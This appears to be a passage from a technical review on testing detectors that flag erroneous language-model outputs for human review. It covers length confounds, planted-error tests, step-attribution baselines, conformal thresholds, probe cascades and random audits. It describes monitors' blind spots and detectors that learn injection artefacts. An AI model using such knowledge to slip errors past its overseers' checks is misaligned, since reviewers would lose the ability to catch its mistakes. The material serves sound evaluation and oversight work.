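### When long outputs really are worse

Correcting for length can discard useful evidence, because long outputs often contain more errors. In one dataset analysed in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), the share of responses with a hallucination rose from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest. *U-Space* (2026) reports that the median incorrect reasoning trace was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median correct one on four benchmarks. Hard problems tend to need more steps, and each extra step can introduce a mistake.

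*TokUR* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a detector can depend on whether token scores are summed or averaged. The method makes small random changes to a model's attention weights, measures the uncertainty of each next-token prediction under those changes, and sums the results over the output. The table compares this sum with the average per token for mathematical solutions by Llama-3.2-1B. Self-Certainty measures how far each next-token distribution is from uniform, and DeepConf is the confidence score described earlier.

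| Score | MATH500, average | MATH500, sum | GSM8K, average | GSM8K, sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokUR, total uncertainty | 0.571 | 0.806 | 0.709 | 0.751 |
| Log-likelihood | 0.554 | 0.794 | 0.690 | 0.737 |
| Self-Certainty | 0.712 | 0.238 | 0.734 | 0.344 |
| DeepConf | 0.718 | 0.258 | 0.757 | 0.388 |

Length alone had an AUROC of 0.763 on MATH500 and 0.657 on GSM8K. On MATH500, the AUROC of TokUR's sum is therefore only about 0.04 higher than that of a token count. Dividing the sum by length on that dataset removes most of its ability to detect errors.

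The low figures for the other two sums have the same cause. Both measure confidence, so summing either one makes long solutions look more confident. Reversing the ranking for Self-Certainty on MATH500 would give an AUROC of 0.762, almost exactly that of length, which suggests that the sum mostly reflects length.

Length normalisation was also harmful in nearly all the settings that Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) tested in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*. The exception was detecting scrambled words in the source text. They also found that part of answer length's apparent value can come from the choice of grader. Answer length was among the three best methods in 31% of question-answering tests when they averaged over several language-model judges, and in 56% when they chose the grader that gave it the best results.

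Biased grading cannot explain every case in which length predicts errors. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) graded answers by exact match, which does not favour short or long outputs, and still found an AUROC of 0.965 for length on one benchmark. Length was more useful on some benchmarks than others, which Althoubi attributes to answer format, such as multiple choice or open-ended. A length rule learned on one task may therefore not carry over to another.

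### Deciding whether to correct

If reviewers want to find as many bad outputs as possible, and labelled outputs show that long ones are worse, the selector should use length as a separate input, with a weight learned from those labels. An uncorrected maximum also favours long outputs, but how much it favours them depends on how many chances they have to score high, not on how often they are wrong.

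The selector should correct for length if the goal is to find errors that length alone doesn't predict. This is the sensible default without labelled errors, because there is no evidence yet that long outputs are worse. It also suits a queue of long proofs, where knowing that long outputs tend to contain errors is little help in deciding which proof to open first.

For summaries and school mathematics, where quality depends on length, Vashurin and colleagues remove the length trend from the uncertainty score, then add back the length trend in quality, estimated from labelled outputs. Before this correction, average token entropy in school mathematics fell as solutions got longer, even though errors became more common. The gain of 0.08 therefore includes what length itself predicts, and does not show that the score got better at separating correct from incorrect solutions of equal length.

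Whichever version a team uses, it should report results both with and without controlling for length. *UMAS* (2026) does this for its method of scoring the uncertainty of systems made up of several language models. The method had an AUROC of 0.745 on all outputs and 0.693 when comparing outputs within the same quarter of the length range, while length alone had 0.663 and 0.560. The method therefore kept most of its advantage over chance when length was held roughly constant.

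Comparing answers within narrow length bands can remove nearly all of length's influence. After *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (2026) matched good and bad answers by length, length alone had AUROCs of 0.500 to 0.530. *VLM-UQBench* (2026) is stricter. It corrects for length in two ways, by comparing answers of identical length and by subtracting the length trend fitted to clean answers, and reports the lower of the two AUROCs. This prevents a detector from looking good only because one correction left some of the length effect.

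## Testing whether a detector finds a local error

A detector can respond to length or other features instead of errors. The most direct check is a planted-error test, in which a tester inserts one error at a known place in a correct output and sees whether the score rises. The tester can also vary the output's length and the error's position to measure how detection changes with each.

### The procedure

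1. Choose outputs that people or test suites have confirmed as correct, and keep them out of the detector's reference set and training data.
2. Insert one error of a known type into each, such as a reversed inequality, a wrong variable name or a theorem with one condition missing. Confirm that the output is now wrong, because a program may still work after the edit.
3. Make another copy with a harmless edit of about the same size in the same place, such as a paraphrase or a consistently renamed variable.
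4. Run the original and both copies through the model to get their hidden states. Score them by the mean, the last token and the separate units.
5. Repeat this with errors near the beginning, middle and end of outputs that have, say, 10, 50 and 200 steps.
6. Plot AUROC against length for each scoring method, with a separate curve for each error type and position. Do the same for the share of bad outputs caught at the false positive rate the review team can accept.

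With causal attention, cutting off the end of a text leaves the earlier hidden states unchanged, so a tester can vary length alone using little compute. For example, a tester can plant an error at step 5 of a 200-step proof, run the model once, and score the first 10, 50 and 200 steps. The hidden states at the error are identical each time, so any change in AUROC comes from the added steps. The last-token summary must instead be tested on complete outputs of different lengths, because a proof cut off at step 10 ends in an unnatural place.

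In the running example, where one step is shifted by 6 standard deviations, the mean's AUROC should fall from 0.91 at 10 steps to 0.62 at 200, while the maximum's should stay above 0.99. If the mean's AUROC stays flat as the number of steps grows, that suggests the error also affects later steps, or the detector is responding to something else about the edited text.

The harmless edits help tell these apart. Suppose the copy with the error scores higher than the original in 90% of pairs, and the copy with the harmless edit scores higher than the original in 85%. The detector is then mostly responding to the presence of an edit, whether or not it introduces an error. The reported AUROC should therefore compare outputs containing errors with outputs containing harmless edits.

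Someone has to check that edits meant to be harmless don't change the meaning. In *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026), a language model reworded steps of agents' runs, and a manual check of 60 rewordings found four that differed slightly in meaning. In a proof, a difference as slight as that between "everywhere" and "almost everywhere" can make a step wrong.

The test also needs enough outputs. With 100 outputs for each combination of length, position and error type, a detection rate of 50% is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way. Testing a few common error types on enough outputs is more useful than testing twenty types on a handful each.

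### Why planted errors may be too easy

When a model makes its own mistake, it has usually assigned the wrong words a reasonable probability. A planted error may be much less probable, and the hidden states may then reflect unlikely words rather than a wrong claim.

The text after the edit can also reveal the error. If a tester changes a sum from 15 to 51 and leaves the rest alone, the next line still uses 15. The model's own mistake would rarely leave that contradiction, because the model would have continued from 51. Regenerating the rest removes the contradiction, but the error can then spread through many later steps and become easier to detect from an average. The model may also correct the error, so the tester has to check that the new output is still wrong.

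Whether it is more realistic to keep the original text after an error or regenerate it depends on the error. Keeping it is reasonable when a misquoted theorem doesn't change the rest of the proof. If later steps use a wrong number, the tester should regenerate those steps.

Regeneration can leave traces of its own. *Who&When Pro* (2026) is a collection of 12,326 failed agent runs, each made by replaying a successful run exactly up to some point and then injecting an error. It keeps only errors that turn success into failure, as *ReCast* (2026) explains, so there is good evidence that the injected error caused the failure. But Xu and Gao found that these errors were very easy to locate without understanding the run.

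One test used 311 runs of a text-game agent, each 30 steps long. An error was injected into each run by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step. The steps after it contained no written reasoning, so choosing the last step with any reasoning found the error in 310 of the runs. A classifier that used only the words of one step at a time found it in all 311. In a second agent system, where reasoning usually continued to the end, the same kind of classifier found 95.2% of the errors. The experiments cannot show whether the words reveal the mistake itself or only the way it was injected.

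A detector trained on such data can learn the artefact. Xu and Gao fine-tuned two language models on the labels from the text-game runs, and both reached at least 99.7% accuracy. When they added plausible reasoning to the steps after the error, accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points. Models without this training lost at most 9 points.

AFTraj, another collection of agent failures, includes injected errors and failures that agents produced on their own. The table shows how often each method identified the first faulty turn. The probe is a linear classifier on hidden states. Only the probe and the word classifier were trained on the task.

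| Method | 108 injected errors | 55 natural failures |
|---|---|---|
| Words of the current turn | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Hidden-state probe | 77.8% | 30.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.1% | 54.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63.9% | 54.5% |

A test on injected errors alone would have ranked the probe first, but the probe did much worse than both language models on natural failures. Differences in subject may explain some of this, because all the coding failures were injected, while most failures in tasks such as web search and tool use were natural. Within those non-coding tasks, the probe's gap between injected and natural failures shrank from 46.9 points to 8.5, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero with only 68 failures.

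Detectors trained on planted errors can sometimes find real ones. *HalluPeer* (2026) trained language models to find invented claims in scientific peer reviews, using only synthetic examples. Among 1,161 real reviews, the best detector caught all 20 that contained an invented claim, though with so few cases its true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 83%. Its false positive rate was 22.1%, which meant roughly 250 false alarms and a precision of about 7%.

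A tester can measure how closely planted errors match a model's own. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) took 100 multiplication traces in which a model had made a calculation error and cut each one just before the mistake. An error generator produced 10,000 wrong versions of the next step, which included nearly all of the model's actual errors. Training on the synthetic errors still failed to make models correct themselves, so results from planted errors may not apply to real ones even when their content matches closely.

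The model that wrote the output is a better source of test errors. The tester can sample many versions of one step from it and insert a wrong one. The tester should still use real errors for the final test, and report those results separately from the results on planted errors.

### Flagging the output and naming the step

A selector has to flag the right outputs, and a reviewer also wants to know where the error is. A detector can do either without the other. Suppose the steps of a good output score 8, 9 and 8, and those of a bad one score 2, 5 and 2, with the error at the second step. The bad output's highest score is at the error, but the good output ranks higher by both the mean and the maximum. A detector that scores a pooled vector may flag the bad output but cannot identify the step.

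Flagging a bad output and naming the wrong step need separate measures. AUROC and the detection rate at a fixed false positive rate measure flagging. Step accuracy is the usual measure of naming. It is the share of bad outputs in which the highest-scoring step is the one with the error. A team should also report how many bad outputs the detector both flags and marks in the right place, because those cases help a reviewer most.

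Many benchmarks test only whether a detector can name the error. *CatchBench* (2026) points out that Who&When Pro starts from runs known to have failed. A high score on it does not show that a detector can pick failed runs out of a mixture of good and bad ones.

### The rule that always names the last step

A method can have high step accuracy for reasons unrelated to the error. Naagarajan and Streif compared methods with rules that ignore the content of a run and always name its first, middle or last step. On three sets of customer-service failures where agents mostly gave up, always naming the last step was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time.

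They therefore report the gain over the best of these rules,

$$L = \text{Acc} - A_{\text{pos}}$$

where $\text{Acc}$ is the method's step accuracy and $A_{\text{pos}}$ is that of the best position rule. On one set of airline failures, their hidden-state distance named the labelled step 53% of the time. On school mathematics from ProcessBench, a language model asked to find the first wrong step was right 52% of the time. The two look equally good until we subtract the position rule. The distance has a gain of 0.53 − 0.88 = −0.35, and the language model has a gain of 0.520 − 0.193 = +0.327.

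The audit covered 14 sets of failures from five benchmarks. The table gives the best result among the methods in the main comparison, which include hidden-state distance, a text-based score and language models acting as judges. Gains were calculated from unrounded figures.

| Failures | Number | Best position rule | Best method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, Llama-8B | 34 | 0.88 (last) | 0.53 | −0.35 |
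| Retail, Llama-8B | 110 | 0.96 (last) | 0.12 | −0.85 |
| Airline, Llama-70B | 39 | 0.67 (last) | 0.31 | −0.36 |
| Airline, Qwen-7B | 47 | 0.15 (last) | 0.32 | +0.17 |
| Airline, Gemma-27B | 27 | 0.41 (last) | 0.44 | +0.04 |
| Who&When, written by hand | 58 | 0.12 (last) | 0.17 | +0.05 |
| Who&When, generated by algorithm | 126 | 0.16 (first) | 0.30 | +0.14 |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 120 | 0.05 (middle) | 0.03 | −0.03 |
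| TRAIL, information retrieval | 113 | 0.10 (middle) | 0.00 | −0.10 |
| TRAIL, coding | 30 | 0.03 (middle) | 0.00 | −0.03 |
| ProcessBench, GSM8K | 200 | 0.19 | 0.52 | +0.33 |
| ProcessBench, MATH | 200 | 0.19 | 0.38 | +0.19 |
| ProcessBench, OlympiadBench | 200 | 0.18 | 0.32 | +0.14 |
| ProcessBench, OmniMATH | 200 | 0.23 | 0.33 | +0.11 |

Six of 30 comparisons between a method and its position rule showed a gain that remained significant after correction for multiple testing. All six involved language models reading ProcessBench solutions. No hidden-state method showed such a gain, and no method did on agent runs.

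Some published systems do better. On the algorithm-generated part of Who&When, RAFFLES, which uses language models to reason about faults, has a reported accuracy of 51.6%, compared with 15.9% for always naming the first step. In a separate test, six of ten published results on Who&When beat the position rule. The choice of rule also matters, because always naming the *second* step is right 26% of the time on the algorithm-generated part, slightly better than the best result in the original Who&When paper.

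### Failures without a decisive step

The last step does so well on the customer-service runs because of how the labels were made. Naagarajan and Streif looked for a decisive step, after which the agent could no longer complete the task. They replayed each failed run on a fresh copy of the database, stopped after every step, and tested whether the correct actions could still produce the required final state. A step was decisive if it changed the answer from yes to no.

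Only 66 of 596 failures had such a step. The labels for the rest mark the point where the agent gave up, which is almost always at or near the end.

On 38 failures with a verified decisive step, the best position rule was right 44.2% of the time, compared with 42.5% for a random guess, so the advantage of naming the last step came from the labelling convention. The convention also caused part of the judges' poor performance. When Naagarajan and Streif told one judge that the give-up point counts as the decisive step, its accuracy on the first set of airline failures rose from 41% to 85%, still just below the position rule.

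The share of failures with a verified step varies widely. It was 36.4% for airline tasks and 2.3% for retail tasks with the same agent, and 87.4% for GPT-4.1 on a telecom benchmark. The share also depends on the definition. In coding runs, 7.6% of failures had a point after which the reference repair, when applied, no longer made the tests pass. If a run instead counts as unrecoverable once the repair no longer fits the changed files, regardless of the tests, the share is 52.4%. A benchmark should report this share and how it was measured.

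A planted-error test can avoid the positional problem by placing errors equally often at every step. Any rule based on position alone is then no better than a random guess.

### When there are several wrong steps

Step accuracy assumes that each bad output has one wrong step, but real agent runs often have more. In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) had experts annotate 148 runs of research and coding agents and found 841 errors, an average of 5.7 per run. Of the 143 runs that Naagarajan and Streif audited, 81.1% had errors marked in more than one place, with an average of four places per run.

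When an output has several wrong steps but a benchmark labels only one, a detector that finds another real error gets no credit. Counting any annotated error as correct is fairer, but it also raises the chance baseline. With four wrong steps among 32, a random guess is right 12.5% of the time instead of 3.1%, so the baseline has to match the scoring rule.

Annotators can also be inconsistent about where they mark an error. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) found that TRAIL's annotators sometimes marked the language model's step and sometimes the tool call, even for related problems. A judge in Naagarajan and Streif's audit never identified the exact TRAIL step but came within two steps in 18% of runs. That may be close enough for a reviewer, so a test could also report accuracy within a small distance, as long as it scores the position rules with the same allowance.

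Yeh and colleagues label a set of steps instead. A step belongs to the set if it is wrong given what came before, the agent does not correct it later, and it contributes to the failure, even if fixing it alone would not rescue the run. This suits runs where several mistakes combine. Annotators have to judge whether each mistake contributed, but they do not have to guess what would have happened after a correction.

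### A high score on very short runs

Wadhwa and Nath (2026) show in *TripletAD* why an overall step accuracy needs a baseline for each kind of run. TripletAD is a small network trained on text embeddings of labelled steps. Training compares examples in groups of three, and every group contains at least one anomaly, so the few labelled errors are used many times. They tested it on part of Who&When Pro.

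| Test runs | Typical length | Random step | TripletAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93 text runs (household tasks) | 30 steps | 3.3% | 79.6% |
| 270 video question-answering runs | 2–3 steps | 46.7% | 65.0% |
| All 363 | | 35.6% | 68.8% |

Overall, TripletAD is right about twice as often as a random guess, but the improvement is very large on the text runs and modest on the video runs, which have few steps to choose from.

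The text result looks less impressive next to Xu and Gao's audit. The 93 test runs come from the 311 text-game runs in that audit, where the word classifier was right every time, so 3.3% is far too low a baseline. This comparison assumes that the step text includes the agent's reasoning, since without it the word classifier found only 21.2% of the errors. For video runs in the same benchmark, Xu and Gao found that always naming the final step was right 63.3% of the time, averaged over two agent systems. That is close to TripletAD's 65.0%, although the sets of runs are not identical.

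Wadhwa and Nath also list accuracies for language-model judges, and the best judge reached 73.9% on text runs. They caution against comparing the judges directly with TripletAD, because TripletAD trained on labelled failures from the same benchmark and the judges did not. The judges' figure also covers 16 kinds of text task, only one of which is in the TripletAD test.

### Cheap baselines

A detector for whole outputs should have to beat four simple scores: the output's length, its number of steps, the model's confidence in its own words, and the distance between the output's text embedding and those of trusted outputs. None of them requires access to hidden states. In a planted-error test, length and step count should have an AUROC of about 0.5. If they do better, the edits have changed the length of the text.

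On natural failures, the baselines need separate fitting for each kind of task. In Naagarajan and Streif's data, transcript length had the overall AUROC of 0.640 given earlier, but the figure was 0.740 for airline runs, where failing agents worked longer, and 0.456 for retail runs, where they stopped slightly sooner.

Beating each baseline separately is still a weak test, because the baselines may do much better together. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) measured what hidden states add to a combined baseline. That baseline used the answer itself, its length and format, its text, the prompt, and the model's confidence, including agreement among repeated answers. They trained one classifier on each kind of information and another to combine the resulting scores. Then they added a hidden-state score and retrained the combining classifier.

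In one task, models had to recall identifiers from cybersecurity catalogues, and an answer counted as wrong if it included an identifier that did not exist. In the other, they answered multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. The table gives AUROCs.

| Task and model | Hidden states alone | Baseline | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers, Qwen-7B | 0.944 | 0.989 | 0.991 | +0.002 |
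| Identifiers, Llama-8B | 0.915 | 0.971 | 0.975 | +0.004 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen-7B | 0.829 | 0.820 | 0.849 | +0.029 |
| Multiple choice, Llama-8B | 0.792 | 0.747 | 0.806 | +0.060 |

Adding hidden states to the baseline raised the AUROC by only 0.002, even though hidden states alone reached 0.944. There was little room for improvement because identifiers recurred across training and test data, and the identifier alone gave an AUROC of 0.983. The gain was larger on multiple choice, but it depended on the baseline. Llama often explained its choice, and including that explanation in the baseline reduced the gain from 0.060 to 0.039. Removing the confidence scores made hidden states look more valuable but lowered the combined detector's accuracy.

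The detector in these experiments did not have to search for an error, because it read the hidden states at the identifiers or the answer letter, where any mistake had to be. In a long proof, a detector that scores each step's hidden state should have to beat one that scores each step's confidence. Average confidence dilutes a local error just as an average hidden state does, so if it were the baseline, an improvement from scoring steps separately could look like a benefit of hidden states.

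## Choosing which outputs a reviewer reads

A detector that passes these tests produces only scores, so a team still has to decide which outputs to read and how many. The team can flag every output that scores above a fixed threshold, or rank all outputs by score and read from the top until the reviewers run out of time.

### A fixed threshold or a ranked list

A threshold controls the false positive rate. To flag 5% of good outputs, the team sets the threshold at the score that 5% of trusted outputs exceed. This works as long as new good outputs score like the trusted ones, but it doesn't limit how many outputs the reviewer has to read. If the number of outputs triples from one week to the next, so does the number of flags.

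A ranked list controls the workload instead. A team that can read 200 outputs a week reads the 200 with the highest scores, even in a week without errors. When the model malfunctions, the team still stops at 200, even if the next few hundred are just as suspicious. Neither method guarantees that reviewers will see any particular share of the errors.

Reviewers' hours are usually fixed, so ranking the outputs is the natural default. The team can still count how many outputs exceed a fixed threshold each week, because a sudden rise suggests that the model or the task has changed.

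If outputs differ a lot in length, the review budget should be in hours. A proof that takes two hours to check and has a 30% chance of being wrong yields, on average, 0.15 bad outputs per hour of reading. A short program that takes ten minutes and has a 10% chance of being wrong yields 0.6. Ranking by yield per hour finds more bad outputs but pushes long proofs to the bottom of the queue, so a team that cares about proofs should reserve hours for them. This ranking also requires actual probabilities of error, which a novelty score doesn't supply.

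### Flags when errors are rare

Naagarajan and Streif added up three scores for each agent run: the hidden-state distance, the distance of the run's text embedding, and whether a tool returned an error. At a 10% false positive rate, the sum caught 63.2% of failed runs with a precision of 98%. Precision was that high only because 144 of the 165 test runs had failed.

They therefore recalculated precision for lower failure rates. If a share $\pi$ of outputs is bad, and the selector flags a share $r$ of the bad outputs and $f$ of the good ones, precision is

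$$\frac{r\pi}{r\pi+f(1-\pi)}$$

The table converts their results to counts for 10,000 outputs, assuming that each takes 15 minutes to read.

| Bad outputs | False positive rate | Flags | Bad outputs found | Precision | Hours of reading | Hours per bad output found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (5%) | 10% | 1,266 | 316 | 0.25 | 317 | 1.0 |
| 500 (5%) | 5% | 763 | 288 | 0.38 | 191 | 0.7 |
| 100 (1%) | 10% | 1,053 | 63 | 0.06 | 263 | 4.2 |
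| 100 (1%) | 5% | 553 | 58 | 0.10 | 138 | 2.4 |

When 1% of outputs are bad, reviewers spend 263 hours to find 63 bad outputs, and another 37 bad outputs go unread. That is about 4.2 hours per bad output found, compared with 25 hours if they read at random.

A reviewer finds far fewer bad outputs per hour near the end of the list than on average. Raising the false positive rate from 5% to 10% adds about 500 flags and 125 hours of reading but finds only five or six more bad outputs, and reading 500 outputs at random would find about five. These figures are rough because the thresholds are based on only 21 successful runs, of which 5% is about one run and 10% about two. Any team can make the same comparison, and should stop reading down the list when the next batch yields no more bad outputs than a random sample of the same size would.

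### Controlling the share of false flags

A team can try to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are false, instead of fixing the false positive rate or the workload. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) shows how to do this using only trusted examples.

Each new output gets a conformal p-value, which is the p-value described earlier for single units, computed here from the scores of whole trusted outputs. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure then selects outputs from a batch of $m$:

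1. Choose the acceptable share of false flags, $q$.
2. Sort the p-values from lowest to highest and call the $i$-th one $p_{(i)}$.
3. Find the largest $i$ for which $p_{(i)}\le iq/m$.
4. Flag the $i$ outputs with the lowest p-values.

Suppose ten outputs have p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.02, 0.035, 0.12, 0.30, 0.41, 0.58, 0.77 and 0.90, and $q$ is 20%. The limits are 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08, 0.10 and so on. The fourth p-value is below its limit and all later ones are above theirs, so the procedure flags the first four outputs. The outputs are in the same order as in a ranked list, but the p-values determine where to stop.

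All the p-values depend on the same trusted set, so they are slightly correlated, which makes some statistical methods fail. Fisher's test, which combines p-values to check whether a batch contains any outliers, should give a false alarm 5% of the time. Bates and colleagues calculate that this rises to 20.5% for large batches three times the size of the trusted set. They prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still works, because the correlation is positive and harmless to it. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) also presents this result.

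The guarantee holds on average over many possible trusted sets, but a team has only one. With 100 trusted outputs and a threshold meant to flag 10% of good outputs, the true share flagged exceeds 15% for about one trusted set in twenty. Bates and colleagues offer stricter p-values that are valid, with a chosen confidence, for the set a team has. With 1,000 trusted outputs and 90% confidence, one version raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038.

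Large batches also need large trusted sets. With 1,000 trusted outputs, no p-value can be lower than about 0.001. For a batch of 10,000 and $q=20\%$, the limit for the $i$-th smallest p-value is $0.00002i$, so the procedure flags nothing unless it can flag at least 50 outputs at once. A weak detector may therefore repeatedly produce an empty list. An empty list contains no false flags, so it satisfies the guarantee even if the batch contains many errors.

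In the theorem, a flag is a false discovery only if the flagged output comes from the same distribution as the trusted outputs. A correct proof by an unfamiliar method therefore counts as a true discovery, even though the reviewer finds nothing wrong with it.

### When trusted outputs stop being representative

Both the threshold and the false discovery procedure assume that new good outputs are exchangeable with the trusted ones, meaning that the two would be statistically indistinguishable if shuffled together. The trusted outputs used to set the threshold must be separate from those used to fit the detector's mean and covariance.

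Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, tested what happens when the first assumption fails. They used classifiers that screen emails for phishing and spam, and set thresholds on legitimate emails alone. With a threshold meant to flag 1% of legitimate emails, set on a collection from the company Enron, a fine-tuned BERT model flagged 2.1% of the legitimate emails in another collection, SpamAssassin. With a threshold set on legitimate emails from SpamAssassin, it flagged 1.1%. In a queue where nearly everything is good, the higher rate almost doubles the number of wasted reviews.

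Language-model outputs can shift more than this. A new model has different hidden states, so old reference vectors are useless for it. Even changing the sampling temperature matters a little. When Naagarajan and Streif raised it from 0 to 0.7, the old reference gave an AUROC of 0.793, and one rebuilt from the agent's successes at the new temperature gave 0.814. Bista and colleagues advise freezing the system after any change to the model or prompt, collecting new good examples, and recalculating the threshold before using it. They recommend at least 1,000 examples, with people reviewing every output until enough are available.

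Undetected errors in the trusted set cause missed detections rather than false alarms. With 1,000 trusted outputs and a 1% threshold, a new output is flagged only if fewer than ten trusted outputs score at least as high. If ten undetected errors have the ten highest scores, a new error has to outscore at least one of them to be flagged. The AUROC can still be high because it does not depend on the threshold.

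A team with labelled errors can control the share of errors among the outputs nobody reads, which may matter more. *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains* (2026) does this for facts that a model extracts from drug labels and radiology reports. On labelled examples, it finds the lowest confidence threshold at which no more than 5% or 10% of the accepted facts are wrong, and sends everything below that threshold to a person. The estimated error rate can be slightly too low, because the same examples are used to choose the threshold and to measure its error rate. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) describes a more cautious method, COIN, which uses an upper confidence bound on the error rate instead. For answers that arrive one at a time, *Online Conformal Selection with Accept-to-Reject Changes* (2025) limits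 the share of bad answers among those it selects.

### A second check before a person reads

A system can use a score that takes little compute to handle the clear cases and pass uncertain ones to a slower, better checker. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* tests such a cascade for detecting cyberattack requests. A probe scores every prompt. The system lets the prompt through if the score is at or below a lower threshold $\tau_1$ and flags it if the score is at or above an upper threshold $\tau_2$. If the score falls between the two, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies the prompt.

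Sending about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error rate than using either the probe or Flash alone. This error rate again counts false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily. The paper also reports that a cascade can beat Flash at roughly one-fiftieth of its cost. Sending 8% of prompts would cost about one-twelfth as much as Flash alone if those prompts were of average length, so the 8% and one-fiftieth figures probably describe different thresholds, unless the prompts sent to Flash were unusually short. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the cost saving is much more certain than the improvement in accuracy.

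The Gemini team chose the thresholds by starting with a system in which the language model, Flash, checks everything. They then gave the probe prompts from both ends of the score range, each time choosing the end where this added less error per call avoided. Beyond a certain point, using Flash more increased errors, because the probe was right about some prompts that Flash got wrong.

In a review queue, the highest-scoring outputs can go straight to a person, while a language model checks those in the middle. In the earlier example, 63 of the 1,053 flagged outputs were bad. Suppose, for simplicity, that a language model reads all the flagged outputs and passes on 80% of the bad ones and 10% of the good ones. The reviewers then get about 150 outputs, a third of them bad, and need 37 hours instead of 263, but about 13 of the bad outputs never reach them.

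That calculation assumes the language model does as well on these outputs as on others. It may do worse if both checkers overlook the same errors, such as a misquoted theorem that reads smoothly. The second checker also has to be good at the task, unlike the language-model judge that ranked agent runs no better than chance.

A language model's scores can be too coarse for a strict threshold. In Bista and colleagues' experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 used only 11 different scores across all the emails. A threshold meant to flag 1% of legitimate emails flagged 4.0% when set on ordinary validation data. Setting it with conformal p-values reduced this to 0.8%, but the share of malicious or unwanted emails caught fell from 93.8% to 87.5%. With GPT-4o, which used ten scores, the same method caught only 56.4%. Averaging three runs at a nonzero temperature produced finer scores and raised the share caught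 to 73.2%, at three times the cost.

### What to show the reviewer

Controlled experiments give mixed evidence on whether marking the suspicious line saves the reviewer time. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) had 29 developers review small programs with planted problems, including logic bugs, duplicated code and misleading documentation. They asked each developer to do one review without help, one starting from comments by ChatGPT (GPT-4), and one starting from comments that identified every planted problem. They told the developers that the last set was also automatic. The experiment produced 72 reviews.

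| Starting point | Planted problems found (median) | Average time | Different lines commented on, all reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 50% | 42 minutes | 484 |
| ChatGPT's comments | 50% | 56 minutes | 371 |
| Comments on every planted problem | 100% | 57 minutes | 407 |

ChatGPT's comments covered 42% of the planted problems on average, so the developers who started from them found few others. Developers working alone found just as many problems and looked at more varied parts of the code. Even perfect comments did not make reviews faster, since reviewers still had to read and check them, though the differences in time were not statistically significant. Current models would write better comments than GPT-4 did, which would bring reviews closer to the bottom row, where reviewers find what the comments point out. Reviewers would still tend to look only where the comments pointed.

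Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, studied highlighting, which is closer to what a token or line score would provide. Thirty programmers each corrected three AI-generated programs, spending up to ten minutes on each. One program had no highlights, one had highlights on tokens the model had given low probability, and one had highlights on tokens programmers were likely to edit.

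| Highlights | Average time | Unit tests passed | Highlighted tokens left unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.28 minutes | 38.3% | |
| Low-probability tokens | 9.58 minutes | 30.0% | 73.9% |
| Tokens likely to need editing | 8.61 minutes | 50.0% | 35.3% |

Programmers worked significantly faster when likely edits were highlighted than when improbable tokens were, but the advantage over no highlights was only marginally significant. The differences in tests passed could be due to chance. The highlights on improbable tokens often marked harmless choices, such as a new variable name, which a novelty score would probably mark too. The highlights on likely edits were based on other programmers' corrections to the same three programs, so they show what is possible with nearly ideal highlights rather than what a detector can deliver.

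A correct highlight can mislead. One of these programs converted numbers to base 7, and its only highlighted token was an unwanted "0". Deleting the "0" made the program pass every test, but it still failed on an edge case the tests did not cover.

Results from everyday use are also mixed. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites an industrial study of 4,335 proposed code changes in which developers acted on many automated comments, but changes took longer to close on average.

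Tufano and colleagues recommend that reviewers read the code before the automatic comments. This won't save time, but it keeps the comments from limiting where reviewers look. For long outputs, where a full reading takes a long time, the reviewer could read backwards from the highlighted step, as with OAT's flags. If the highlighted step is correct, the rest of the output remains unchecked, and the reviewer should note that in the review record.

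### Reading some outputs at random

Reviewers who read only high-scoring outputs don't learn what the score misses. In the example with 100 bad outputs, they find 63 and cannot tell whether another 10 or 200 remain among the 8,947 unflagged outputs.

Reviewers can estimate how many bad outputs the selector missed by reading a random sample of the unflagged ones. If they read 300 and find two bad ones, about 60 of the 8,947 unflagged outputs are probably bad, so the selector caught roughly half of all bad outputs. The 95% confidence interval for that share runs from about 23% to 90%, so one small audit gives only a rough estimate when errors are rare. Reviewing 20 random outputs a week, however, builds a sample of about 1,000 in a year.

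Random reviews also supply trusted outputs that represent normal work. Bista and colleagues note that confirmed-good examples are rarely a random sample, because they depend on what the system cleared and what people happened to check. This bias can grow each time the team rebuilds its trusted set. Suppose a selector flags the highest-scoring 10% of good outputs, and the team builds its next trusted set only from the good outputs that weren't flagged. A new threshold that flags 10% of that set will also flag the tenth that was left out, for a total of 19% of all good outputs.

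Adding back the flagged outputs that reviewers cleared can push the threshold too far the other way. The team would have 990 cleared outputs but only about 298 good outputs from the random audit, so high scores would be heavily overrepresented. Reviewers read all of the flagged outputs but only one in 30 of the unflagged ones, so each audited output should count about 30 times as much as a flagged one. The same weights are useful for retraining a probe, which would otherwise learn mostly from errors that the old score could already detect.

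Reviewers should not know which outputs came from the random sample. They might read those less carefully, and the audit would then underestimate the number of missed errors.

### Dividing the budget between two scores

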